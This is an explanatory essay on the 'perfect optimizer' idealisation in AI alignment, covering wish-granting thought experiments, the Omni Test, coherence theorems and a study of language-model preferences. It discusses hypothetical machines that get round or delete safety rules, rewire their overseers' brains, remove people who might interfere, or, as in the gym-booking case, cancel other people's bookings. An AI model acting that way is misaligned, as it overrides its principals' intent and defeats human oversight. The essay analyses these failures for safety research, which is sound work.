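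The tester does not know everything, so she usually can't work out which outcome would be best by a given goal. She can still look for a possible outcome that she would hate but that ranks higher by that goal than the one she intended. If she finds one, she knows that the perfect optimizer would not choose the outcome she intended. It might choose a pleasant one instead, but the goal doesn't ensure this.

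### The Outcome Pump

The best-known test of this kind uses the Outcome Pump, the wish-granting device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner specifies heads and then tosses a coin, he will see heads. He never experiences a reset, because in the story's physics any future with a reset is inconsistent and so never happens.

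The owner can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, using what Yudkowsky calls the future function. An outcome with ordinary probability p and reset probability r ends up with a probability proportional to p × (1 − r). For a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, this gives ½ × 0.01 for heads and ½ × 0.99 for tails, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

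The same method can maximize a quantity. Suppose a machine produces unpredictable amounts of money. The owner sets the probability of a reset to 99.999999% if the machine produces $10 and 99.99999% if it produces $100, so $100 is ten times as likely to avoid a reset. He continues in the same way for larger sums, and does not need to know the largest amount the machine could produce.

In the story, the Pump's owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of her, uses the Pump's scanners to pick out her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

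The Pump has an emergency button for such cases. Futures in which the owner presses it have a reset probability of nearly 1, which is supposed to rule out anything he would badly regret. But the button also makes the Pump favour futures in which he has something to regret and can't press it, for example because a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it.

If the owner excludes explosions, his mother might instead fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. He could exclude that too, but each exclusion records only one of the judgements he would make if he saw the result. Yudkowsky argues that a wish patched this way would grow into a giant table of the owner's verdicts on every possible course of events.

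The wish sounds safe because people do not consider plans they would find appalling. A neighbour who heard "Get my mother out!" might help or might pretend not to hear, but blowing up the building would not occur to him. Yudkowsky compares this to the mistake of some early biologists, who thought that selection in favour of small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters tried this in the laboratory, the animals ate one another, especially the immature females. This also kept the populations small, but the biologists had thought only of solutions they would have liked.

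The owner wants his mother to survive without being burned or terrified, and to stay in touch with her friends. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but would rather the dog lived. Yudkowsky thinks the shortest complete description of such judgements is very long, though finite because a brain is finite. In his view, any wish much shorter than this description is unsafe, because nobody can tell in advance which judgements will matter.

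He therefore divides genies into three kinds. Some are too weak or unintelligent to be very dangerous. Others, such as the Outcome Pump, are powerful but do not share the wisher's values, so no wish made to them is safe. The rest share the wisher's values, so a person can safely tell them "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", though they hardly need to be told.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the post because people were citing it as evidence that he had once expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the post is about how complex those values are, and that its main example isn't an AI. He said the complexity matters to AI because it affects how much someone must get into a machine to give it the right goals. The Pump fits this reading well, since it has no mind and so cannot misunderstand anybody. But the post also classifies genies by their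 power and intelligence, so it is easy to see why readers took it to be partly about capable machines.

One commenter doubted that a safe genie would need every detail. Suppose he wishes for a long life, and the genie has to choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. He isn't sure which he would prefer, so he would hardly mind if the genie chose wrong. He would mind very much if it turned him into a fungal colony, but that outcome is easy to judge. This suggests that a wish can leave out many fine distinctions but must still cover all the large ones.

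### How much a wish leaves out

The room with ten switches can be used to measure the gap between what someone asks for and what she wants. Suppose a woman wants eight named switches each in a particular position, including switch 1 on, and does not care about the other two. Four of the room's 1,024 states would satisfy her. But she asks only for "switch 1 on", which is true of 512 states. A perfect optimizer given that goal has no reason to prefer one of these states to another. If it picks one at random, her chance of getting what she wants is 4/512, or 1 in 128.

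Her wish specifies only 1 of the 8 bits in what she wants, so her chance of getting it is 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. Mentioning a second switch improves her chances to 1 in 64, and a third to 1 in 32. She can be certain of success only if she mentions all eight. This is easy in a small room, but the owner of the Outcome Pump doesn't know how many things he would have to mention.

However, the definition of a perfect optimizer does not specify how it breaks ties. Suppose it changes as few switches as possible, and the other seven named switches are already where the woman wants them. The optimizer then turns on switch 1, leaves the rest alone and satisfies her every time. Ordinary requests rely on something like this rule, as when a host asks a guest to open the window without adding that the guest should leave the furniture where it is.

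This is a real objection to the Outcome Pump, because the Pump favours futures that were fairly likely anyway. Suppose that, without the Pump, the mother has a 1 in 100 chance of a safe rescue by firefighters, a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling from a window and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. If the owner asks only that she end up outside, and gives all three outcomes the same reset probability, the firefighters rescue her about 91% of the time and the explosion happens about once in 11,000 times. The explosion becomes as likely as the rescue only if the future function makes it 10,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset, which a steep enough reward for distance would do. Much of the danger therefore comes from asking for as much distance as possible, and "no wish is safe" seems too strong for a Pump with a less steep function.

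The owner could also avoid describing the outcome. He could ask for a future in which he presses a button marked "satisfied", and resolve to press it only if his mother is safe or a die comes up six ten times in a row. The chance of ten sixes is about 1 in 60 million, so the Pump would be more likely to produce them than anything much less probable, such as a spontaneous rearrangement of his brain. But an accidental twitch of his finger on the button is much more likely than ten sixes, so he should probably require a password as well.

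A rule of least change can also make matters worse. If one of the other seven switches starts in the wrong position, the optimizer will leave it there and the woman will never get what she wants, whereas a random choice gave her a small chance. Somebody must decide what counts as a small change. If the measure is how much matter moves, disturbing a few molecules in the Pump's scanner so that it registers the mother as outside is a smaller change than moving her. A tester can treat "with as little change as possible" as part of the wish and examine the longer wish in the same way.

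The Pump's bias towards likely futures is also one way it falls short of a perfect optimizer. A perfect optimizer can bring about any possible outcome directly, so a rescue is as easy for it as an explosion.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm apply the test to moral theories. They imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that announces it will return in fifty years and require a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody gives it one, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

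Two properties of the genie make trouble likely. Its superpower lets it reshape the world by methods no human would expect. Its literalness means that it follows only precise rules and values, without the common sense people use to fill in the rest. These properties correspond roughly to two assumptions about the perfect optimizer, that it can bring about any outcome and that it takes its goal as given.

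Muehlhauser and Helm work through several theories, some with the genie and some with their "machine superoptimizer".

| Goal | A likely result |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure (hedonistic utilitarianism) | Copies of the smallest possible mind fill the universe, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience |
| Minimise human suffering (negative utilitarianism) | All humans die painlessly |
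| Maximise the satisfaction of human desires | People's brains are altered so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground |

The first result depends on what "pleasure" means. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a kind of gloss that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. An optimizer told to maximise human pleasure in this sense could add the gloss to every sensation people have, or only to one that is easy to supply, such as the sensation of lying still. If pleasure includes any reward signal in any mind, even a digital one, the optimizer could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number.

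A goal of satisfying people's desires may be less safe than it seems, because an optimizer could achieve it by changing what people want. This would remove two obstacles. One person's desires can be inconsistent, so that no possible world satisfies them all, and two people may want things that only one of them can have. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Muehlhauser and Helm quote, warns against a machine that ensures our values are fulfilled "by changing our values".

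Adding rules does not help much. If a rule such as "do not harm humans" is separate from the machine's goal, the machine has a reason to get round it or delete it. If the rule is part of the goal, somebody must define "harm", and defining it in terms of pain raises the same difficulties as pleasure.

Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that people could simply write down what they want. They describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. One man said "I like her smile", although he had chosen a woman with a solemn face.

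As an alternative, they suggest giving the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had thought harder. They acknowledge that this raises questions about whose values to use, how to work out what those people would want, and whether the answers would agree.

Muehlhauser and Helm call their examples intuition pumps and don't claim to have shown that every moral theory fails. They leave out many theories, including virtue ethics and several versions of Kant's theory, and invite readers to test those themselves. Showing what a theory recommends also doesn't prove the recommendation wrong, so a committed hedonist can accept what the perfect optimizer would do with hers. If pleasure is the only good, a universe full of tiny contented minds is the best one possible, and our horror at it shows only that people are used to valuing other things.

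An analysis published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, is favourable to the thought experiment but argues that it is not enough by itself. In its reconstruction, the larger argument about AI has three premises: a vastly more powerful entity whose goals conflict with ours would probably be our doom, any superintelligent machine we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than us, and its goals are likely to conflict with ours. The Golem Genie mainly supports the last premise, by suggesting that even well-meant goals can have terrible results. The story assumes the genie's power, so it is no evidence that a real machine would have such power. The analysis notes that some people think a superintelligent machine could be kept in a "box", unable to act on the world.

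The IEET also notes that the argument treats a machine's goals as separable from the parts that carry them out. A tester relies on the same assumption when giving one agent a series of different goals. If engineers could not separate the two in practice, testing the goal alone would miss part of what determines the machine's behaviour.

### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Unbounded analysis applies a similar idealisation to computer programs. It is the study of what a program would do with unlimited computing power, or of whether any program with that much power could solve a given problem.

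Chess shows why this can be useful. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the last, because the opponent is free to choose.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1950 how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would examine every legal continuation to the end of the game and work backwards. The same method works in a smaller game, where two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing one or two matches can win at once. A player facing three will lose, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. With four matches,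 a player should therefore take one. This reasoning also works for chess, which has a finite number of possible games because a long enough run of moves without a capture or pawn move counts as a draw.

Nobody could run Shannon's perfect program, because chess has far too many continuations. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov only 47 years later, after several new ideas. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the machine had to compute. Someone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less.

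One way the method can go wrong is by removing the difficulty along with the limits. Suppose the question is how a machine could safely design a successor at least as capable as itself. An unlimited machine could simulate the successor exactly to see what it would do, but an exact simulation requires the first machine to be larger than the second. This avoids the original question of how a machine could trust something it cannot fully predict. The remedy is to state what the simplification removed and require the next solution to address it.

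The other way is to hide the difficulty in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. An early programmer might have written that a chess machine should always choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". She would notice the gap when she had to write the code to compute ideal goodness. There is a similar gap if someone adapts the formula for an agent outside its world to an agent inside it by adding "plus the value of any effects on the agent itself", without saying how to calculate that value.

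The perfect optimizer is assumed to receive its goal from outside, so the idealisation cannot help with the question of how to get a goal into a mind. A wish such as "do whatever is best" also passes the test too easily, because all the difficulty is in saying what "best" means.

### The Omni Test

The Omni Test applies the same approach to the design of a whole AI system. Designers consider what would happen if the system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a catastrophe, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the system will never have such knowledge or power.

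If rocket engineers found that their software would crash and destroy the engines whenever four planets lined up, they would fix the fault even if the planets were not due to line up for another hundred years. The fault shows that the program handles a general kind of case badly, and the same weakness might appear in more ordinary situations. Supporters of the test make a similar argument about a system that is safe only because it does not know enough to do harm. They ask why anyone would write a program that searches for ways to hurt people and then rely on the search failing.

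A system can pass the Omni Test without having a perfect goal. If its designers plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button when they see one, the plan fails because it assumes they will have time to react. A system that detects its own new abilities and stops until someone has approved them could pass. So could one that takes only kinds of action its users have already approved, because sudden access to a million new kinds would not change what it does. Designers can still add physical barriers, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the first protection fails.

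Most engineers design for a limited range of conditions. A bridge that can carry a hundred lorries is a good bridge, even though it would collapse under a million. The Omni Test sets a stricter standard for AI for two reasons. Designers have no reliable way to set an upper limit on what a very capable system might learn or do. Also, unlike lorries on a bridge, a system that is searching for a way to achieve something may find the one case its designers overlooked.

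Failing the test is therefore weak evidence about what a limited system will do. A program that can only recommend films might do terrible things if it became all-powerful, but it may be safe on a television. The test is more useful when designers are unsure how capable the system will become.

### Unbounded atomic optimisation

*Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, weakens the idealisation. It describes "unbounded atomic optimisation", where optimisation means pushing the world into a particular set of states. "Unbounded" means that the amount of optimisation is finite but has no known limit. "Atomic" comes from distributed computing, where an atomic operation is one that no other process can observe half-finished. Here it means that nobody can, in practice, interrupt the optimisation.

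A perfect optimizer acts instantly, so nobody has time to interrupt it. Conjecture's version can be much slower. People may be unable to stop a process because it runs faster than they can react, because they do not understand what it is doing, or because stopping it would require an agreement they cannot reach. A fishing industry that takes twenty years to empty a sea might count as such a process if no country will stop before the others do.

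Conjecture then asks what else would make such a process dangerous, and considers two kinds of goal. The first is a modest goal that many outcomes the wisher doesn't want would also meet. Someone who asks to be rich might define this as a ten-digit bank balance, but many states of the world with that balance are terrible, including some in which he is dead. The second is a goal that must be met with near certainty and then maintained. Conjecture's example is making 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, which it estimates is about twice the current number. Reaching that number does not require anything drastic, but the process can use any spare capacity to make failure less likely, for instance by reorganising the Earth around paperclip factories and removing the people who might interfere.

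A perfect optimizer would have no reason to take these precautions, because it cannot fail. Its only problem with a modest goal is that many outcomes meet it equally well. A test that uses the perfect optimizer could therefore miss a danger that comes from an agent being powerful but uncertain.

The other kind of goal is to maximise something. Conjecture thinks this will end badly if the outcomes the wisher had in mind score much less than the maximum, and every outcome above some achievable score is terrible. Suppose each switch in the ten-switch room controls a lamp, and the woman wants enough light to read by. Five lamps would do, but all ten would overload the wiring and start a fire. If she asks for as many lamps as possible, the perfect optimizer turns on all ten. If the wiring were stronger, the same wish would be harmless. These two conditions are helpful because they show where someone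 could intervene, for example by choosing a different goal or showing that the terrible outcomes are out of reach.

### Would a capable agent take a wish literally?

Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that stories like these contradict themselves. His main example is a machine that is programmed to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. The machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it thinks benevolence might include doing something to people violently against their will. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains and keeping them in bottles.

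The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and later filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine able to take over a galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore traces the problem to a type of design in which the machine has explicitly stated goals and uses logic to work out how to achieve them. Such a machine would know that its definitions were vague, that its probabilities might be wrong and that it had cut its searches short for lack of time. Yet when its programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake, it carries on. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and cites the Golem Genie as evidence that people take it seriously.

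Loosemore contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which large numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints reasonably well. No single statement of a goal decides what such a system does, so one badly worded statement cannot ruin everything. He adds that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion human beings are already examples of the other kind. He first predicted that a machine with the contradictory design would notice the contradiction and make itself safe. In the later version of his essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he is slightly more cautious and expects the machine to make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

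The main reply is that an agent can understand an intention without being moved by it. A salesman may know that a customer wants a cheap phone and has no use for insurance, and still sell her an expensive phone with insurance. Knowing what she wants even makes this easier. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* makes the same point about the dopamine drip. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine listens to the protests and understands that its programmers regard the goal as a mistake. It has no doubts to overcome and doesn't need to believe it is infallible, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

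This answers the charge of contradiction by showing that a machine could be very capable and still give people something they did not mean. It does not show that a real machine would do so. Loosemore's question about design remains, because whether a machine's knowledge of people's intentions affects what it does depends on how it was built.

The programmers could try to make the connection themselves by telling the machine to do what they mean. But they have to put this instruction into an early version of the machine, before it can understand what "what we mean" refers to. Although a later version may understand the phrase better than they do, it will have whatever goal the early version actually received.

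Programmers could instead require the machine to check with them before it acts. Yudkowsky thought this was a good idea but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they were always satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. He is right if checking is a fixed step before every action. But if the goal is only to end up with satisfied programmers, the machine could achieve it by either checking or rewiring. A perfect optimizer could respect the fixed step if it ranked whole histories and gave the lowest rank to every history in which it acted without checking, though someone would still have to define what counts as checking.

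Another objection is that programmers normally optimise a function over a specified range of inputs. Someone looking for a cancer drug might write a function that scores molecules by their effect on a simulated cell, then ask a powerful optimizer for the molecule with the highest score. The optimizer can't propose killing all the patients, which would also get rid of cancer, because it can only return a molecule. The researchers can also examine the molecule before they give it to anyone. On this argument, "cure cancer" seems dangerous only because the story treats it as a goal about the state of the whole world, which is much harder to write down and is not where a sensible programmer would start.

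The perfect optimizer has no such restriction, because it ranks complete outcomes and brings about the best one at once, before anyone can inspect it. The objection therefore shows that some useful optimizers differ from the perfect one in ways that make them safer. It is less reassuring when people want a machine to both make the drug and deliver it to every patient, since that goal does concern the wider world.

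In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compare AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with the genies of folklore. They describe an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings, and propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. They think that today's systems do not yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. The gym case fits that explanation, but it would also fit an agent that understood the context and ignored it. Asking the agent beforehand whether its user would want it to cancel a stranger's booking would help distinguish the two.

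## The view that capable minds come to resemble it

A tester can use the perfect optimizer without believing that any real mind is like it. Some writers also claim that minds behave more like it as they get better at achieving what they want, although none ever matches it completely. On this view, the perfect optimizer is also a rough guide to how capable minds will behave.

The argument is that a mind that works against itself loses things it wants, and that a more capable mind should lose fewer of them. Learning, training, natural selection and reflection all tend to remove self-defeating habits. Once enough of these habits are gone, an observer can describe the mind's choices as maximising a single utility function. Writers in the field call this property coherence and the arguments for expecting it coherence arguments.

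### Paying to go round in a circle

A woman prefers a red coat to a blue one, the blue coat to a green one, and the green coat to the red one. She owns the green coat. A dealer offers her the blue coat in exchange for the green one and £1, and she accepts because she likes blue better. He then offers her the red coat for the blue one and £1, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers her the green coat for the red one and £1. She accepts, and now has the coat she started with and £3 less. If her preferences stay the same, he can repeat the three trades.

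Philosophers call this a money pump. The woman would rather have kept the green coat and the £3, so she loses by her own standards. If she had ranked the coats red, blue, green, the dealer could have sold her at most two exchanges.

Dealers like this are rare, but circular preferences can do harm even without one. A man who keeps moving his sofa between three corners of a room, preferring each new corner to the last, wastes effort. Natural selection works against animals that waste energy this way, and training that grades a machine by its results works against similar waste in machines.

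### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The money pump supports only one requirement, that preferences should not run in a circle. An agent that faces uncertainty has to satisfy more than this before anyone can describe it as maximising expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly what. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are options with a stated probability for each outcome. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists its four axioms. In terms of the diner who prefers curry to soup and soup to toast, they are:

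- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If she likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence. Because she prefers curry to soup, she also prefers a coin toss between curry and toast to a coin toss between soup and toast. The same holds for any other probability and any other third meal.
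- Continuity. A large enough chance of curry, with toast otherwise, is better than soup. A small enough chance of curry is worse than soup.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof also shows how to derive the utilities. We can set the utility of toast at 0 and curry at 10, then find the chance of curry at which the diner would be indifferent between the gamble and a guaranteed bowl of soup. If it is 60%, soup has a utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, the figure used earlier.

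The theorem describes agents that satisfy its axioms. It does not show that any agent will satisfy them, and it does not mention exploitation or loss. The coherence argument therefore needs a further premise, that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose something it cares about. Money pumps are supposed to support this premise. The perfect optimizer needs only Completeness and Transitivity because it never gambles, but the agents that might come to resemble it do gamble and so need all four axioms.

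### Efficiency

A coherent agent can still be bad at getting what it wants. A chess player who always prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing has consistent preferences but may lose every game. The view therefore needs a standard of ability as well as consistency, and perfection is too high a standard for any real agent.

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, proposes a weaker standard than perfect optimisation. An agent is efficient, relative to a particular person and kind of task, if that person cannot predict any of its errors. The article applies this standard to both beliefs and actions.

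For beliefs, efficiency means that an observer cannot tell which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. An efficient agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but the observer should not expect it to guess 10% too high, because the agent could use any reasoning that led her to expect this to correct its guess. Share prices are the nearest familiar example. They are often wrong, but someone who thinks she can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large companies over the next month is almost certainly mistaken.

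For actions, it means the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy she can think of. Suppose someone claims that a very capable machine that wants paperclips would follow plan X, and she thinks of a plan Y that should produce more. She can conclude that the machine won't follow X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. But the machine may not follow Y either, because there may be a better plan Z that neither person has thought of.

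The perfect optimizer is efficient relative to everyone. A chess program that loses to a stronger program can still be efficient relative to a casual player, who will never find a better move than the program's. Corporations are not efficient even relative to outsiders. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it sacks its chief executive, which suggests that many people had seen the mistake long before the company corrected it.

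Efficiency also explains why a casual player facing a program like Deep Blue can predict the result but not the moves. If she could foresee every move, she could play just as well by making those moves herself. Perhaps she finds five moves plausible on each of the program's turns. Over ten turns, that gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences. She cannot tell which one she will see, but she can be confident that the program will win because it will avoid the sequences that lose.

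As with the perfect optimizer, the forecast depends on knowing the goal and what is achievable. Both are easy to find out in chess, but a forecaster may know neither for a mind that acts in the wider world.

One commenter on the article doubted that efficiency was the right threshold, since a machine that is better than people at some things and worse at others could already be dangerous. The commenter thought that few arguments about very capable machines required a stronger assumption than this. A reply conceded that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

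Another commenter tried to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter assumed that it corrects any bias it knows about, and that it predicts the errors in its own estimates better than humans do. On these assumptions, if a human could predict one of its errors, the machine could too, and would already have corrected it. The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption. A machine could be the better judge of its errors overall without being the better judge of each one, just as an editor who catches far more misprints than her husband may still miss one that he sees.

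### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts the mathematics but denies that it implies much about how capable agents will behave. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to construct a utility function for any agent. The function assigns 1 to the action the agent would take after each possible history of events and 0 to every other action, and after a single departure from those actions it assigns 0 forever. The agent therefore gets the highest possible score by doing what it was going to do anyway.

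A robot whose motors follow a random number generator also maximises a utility function of this kind. It jerks about without getting anywhere and does not protect its power supply. Nobody would call it goal-directed, but it is coherent. If every possible behaviour is coherent, then we cannot rule out any behaviour by learning that capable minds will be coherent.

The same defence works for the woman with the coats. Perhaps she enjoys exchanging coats and thinks £1 is a fair price for the pleasure. If so, she has had three enjoyable afternoons for £3, and the dealer has not exploited her. The money pump counts against her only if she cares solely about the coat and the money she ends up with.

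*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examined this disagreement and concluded that Shah was broadly correct, although its author later lost confidence in the definitions it used. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts the logical point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* does too, calling Shah's argument technically sound, but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and pursuing goals.

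One way to restore the connection is to restrict what the utility function can be about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2024) uses a setting where the present state and the agent's action fix the next state, and only the state at a final time has any value. Behaviour can be incoherent in this setting. Suppose a robot starts the day in either the hall or the yard. From either place, it can reach the kitchen or the shed by five o'clock. If it starts in the hall it goes to the kitchen, and if it starts in the yard it goes to the shed. Unless the robot is indifferent between the kitchen and the shed, no ranking of where it ends up explains both choices. An observer would have to see both journeys to detect the incoherence.

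Another is to require the utility function to be shorter than the behaviour it explains. Yudkowsky used a similar rule to exclude a mind that supposedly wanted exactly the coin flips that came up. The random robot's utility function fails this test because it has to list every movement. "It wants to win at chess" passes because six words account for thousands of moves.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives a different answer in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argues that coherence arguments can discourage a kind of behaviour even though they permit it, just as a sugar tax discourages people from buying sugar but still lets them buy as much as they like. Someone who already cares about money, and notices that her taste in coats is costing her £3 a week, will probably change her mind about one of the coats. She could instead decide that she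 loves being £3 poorer and be equally coherent, but people rarely resolve such a conflict that way.

Defenders also point to how people make machines. If engineers grade a delivery robot by how many parcels arrive, training will not make it prefer one particular series of random jerks, because jerking delays the parcels. This seems to be the best reply, but it changes the argument, which now depends on the fact that engineers train robots to produce outcomes their customers want. No theorem could establish that fact, and a mind that came about in some other way might not be goal-directed.

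### Can a capable mind leave some things unranked?

Thornley's own objection concerns Completeness. An agent can violate this axiom even though it has to do something when it faces two options. A man who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if he has no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not help him decide. Thornley calls this second kind of case a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates Completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

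A dealer might try to exploit the gap. He lets the man take the egg now, or wait and then choose between the album and the egg with a $1 fee. The man doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so he may wait. He doesn't prefer the album to the egg with the fee either, so he may then take the egg and pay. He would have paid a dollar more than he needed to for the egg, even though he knew in advance what the offers would be.

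However, his preferences never force him to do this. He can adopt the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. After turning down the free egg, he will refuse the egg with the fee and take the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump against Completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

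Thornley found no other theorem that supports the claim. Dutch book arguments show that a person with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but this constrains her beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem is about policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for all four axioms, but those for the three axioms other than Completeness assume that Completeness holds. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who he thinks overlooked that axiom.

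In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic called the title "just straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems Thornley cites are real and relevant to agents that act coherently. The dispute is partly about words, since Thornley does not deny the theorems, only that any of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else lose out. Defenders of Completeness have also asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and useful system that has preferential gaps and doesn't look foolish. The request is reasonable, though people with such gaps are easy to find. For example, a sensible woman may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, even if the medical career paid an extra £100 a year.

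Two features of the policy weaken its effect. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, so a forgetful agent can still lose the dollar. The policy also makes the agent look more decisive as the trades go on. Once the man has passed up the free egg, he will always take the album over the egg with the fee, as if he preferred it. In a new series of trades, though, he might take either.

If gaps survive in very capable minds, then such minds come to resemble something less strictly defined than the perfect optimizer, whose definition requires a ranking in which any two outcomes are comparable. The man has no such ranking, so if he could have either the egg or the album but not both, there would be no best outcome for him to bring about. An observer could predict that he would not pay a needless fee, but not which of the two he would choose.

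### Do larger language models have more orderly preferences?

These arguments leave open the empirical question of whether minds become more coherent as they become more capable. Researchers can test this on large language models, because developers release them in a range of sizes and researchers can ask each one thousands of questions.

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the outcomes in pairs to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and told the models to answer only "A" or "B". A model's "preference" here is just its pattern of answers. They presented each pair several times and in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as having no preference.

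They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their method, each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 84% of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so if two numbers for each outcome predict the answers, the answers must be quite orderly.

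The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and produced fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, while the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to the expected utility rule. They compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average of its utilities for the two results. The difference was smaller in larger models, including when the models had to estimate the probabilities. They also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

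This is the most direct evidence for the view. It is strong on Transitivity but weaker on Completeness, because the models had to pick A or B, and a confident answer does not prove that there is no preferential gap. Thornley's test would be to add a dollar to one option in a close pair and see whether the answers shift.

Some of the other results suggest a lack of coherence. GPT-4o might deny valuing the people of one country above another when asked directly, but its pairwise choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If it had a single utility function, its answers to both kinds of question should agree.

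The study also measured how models value money at different dates. For GPT-4o, the best fit was a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and this kind of curve fitted better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting is also a standard example of how an agent can be turned into a money pump. Suppose an agent divides any sum that is n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which it values at only $682. If both payments are two years further off, it values them at $294 and $326, so it prefers the larger one. Once the two years have passed, it will prefer the smaller one, so a dealer could charge it to swap to the larger payment at the start and back to the smaller one later. An agent that kept to the curve over those two years could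 be exploited in this way, but a language model that answers separate questions does not persist through them.

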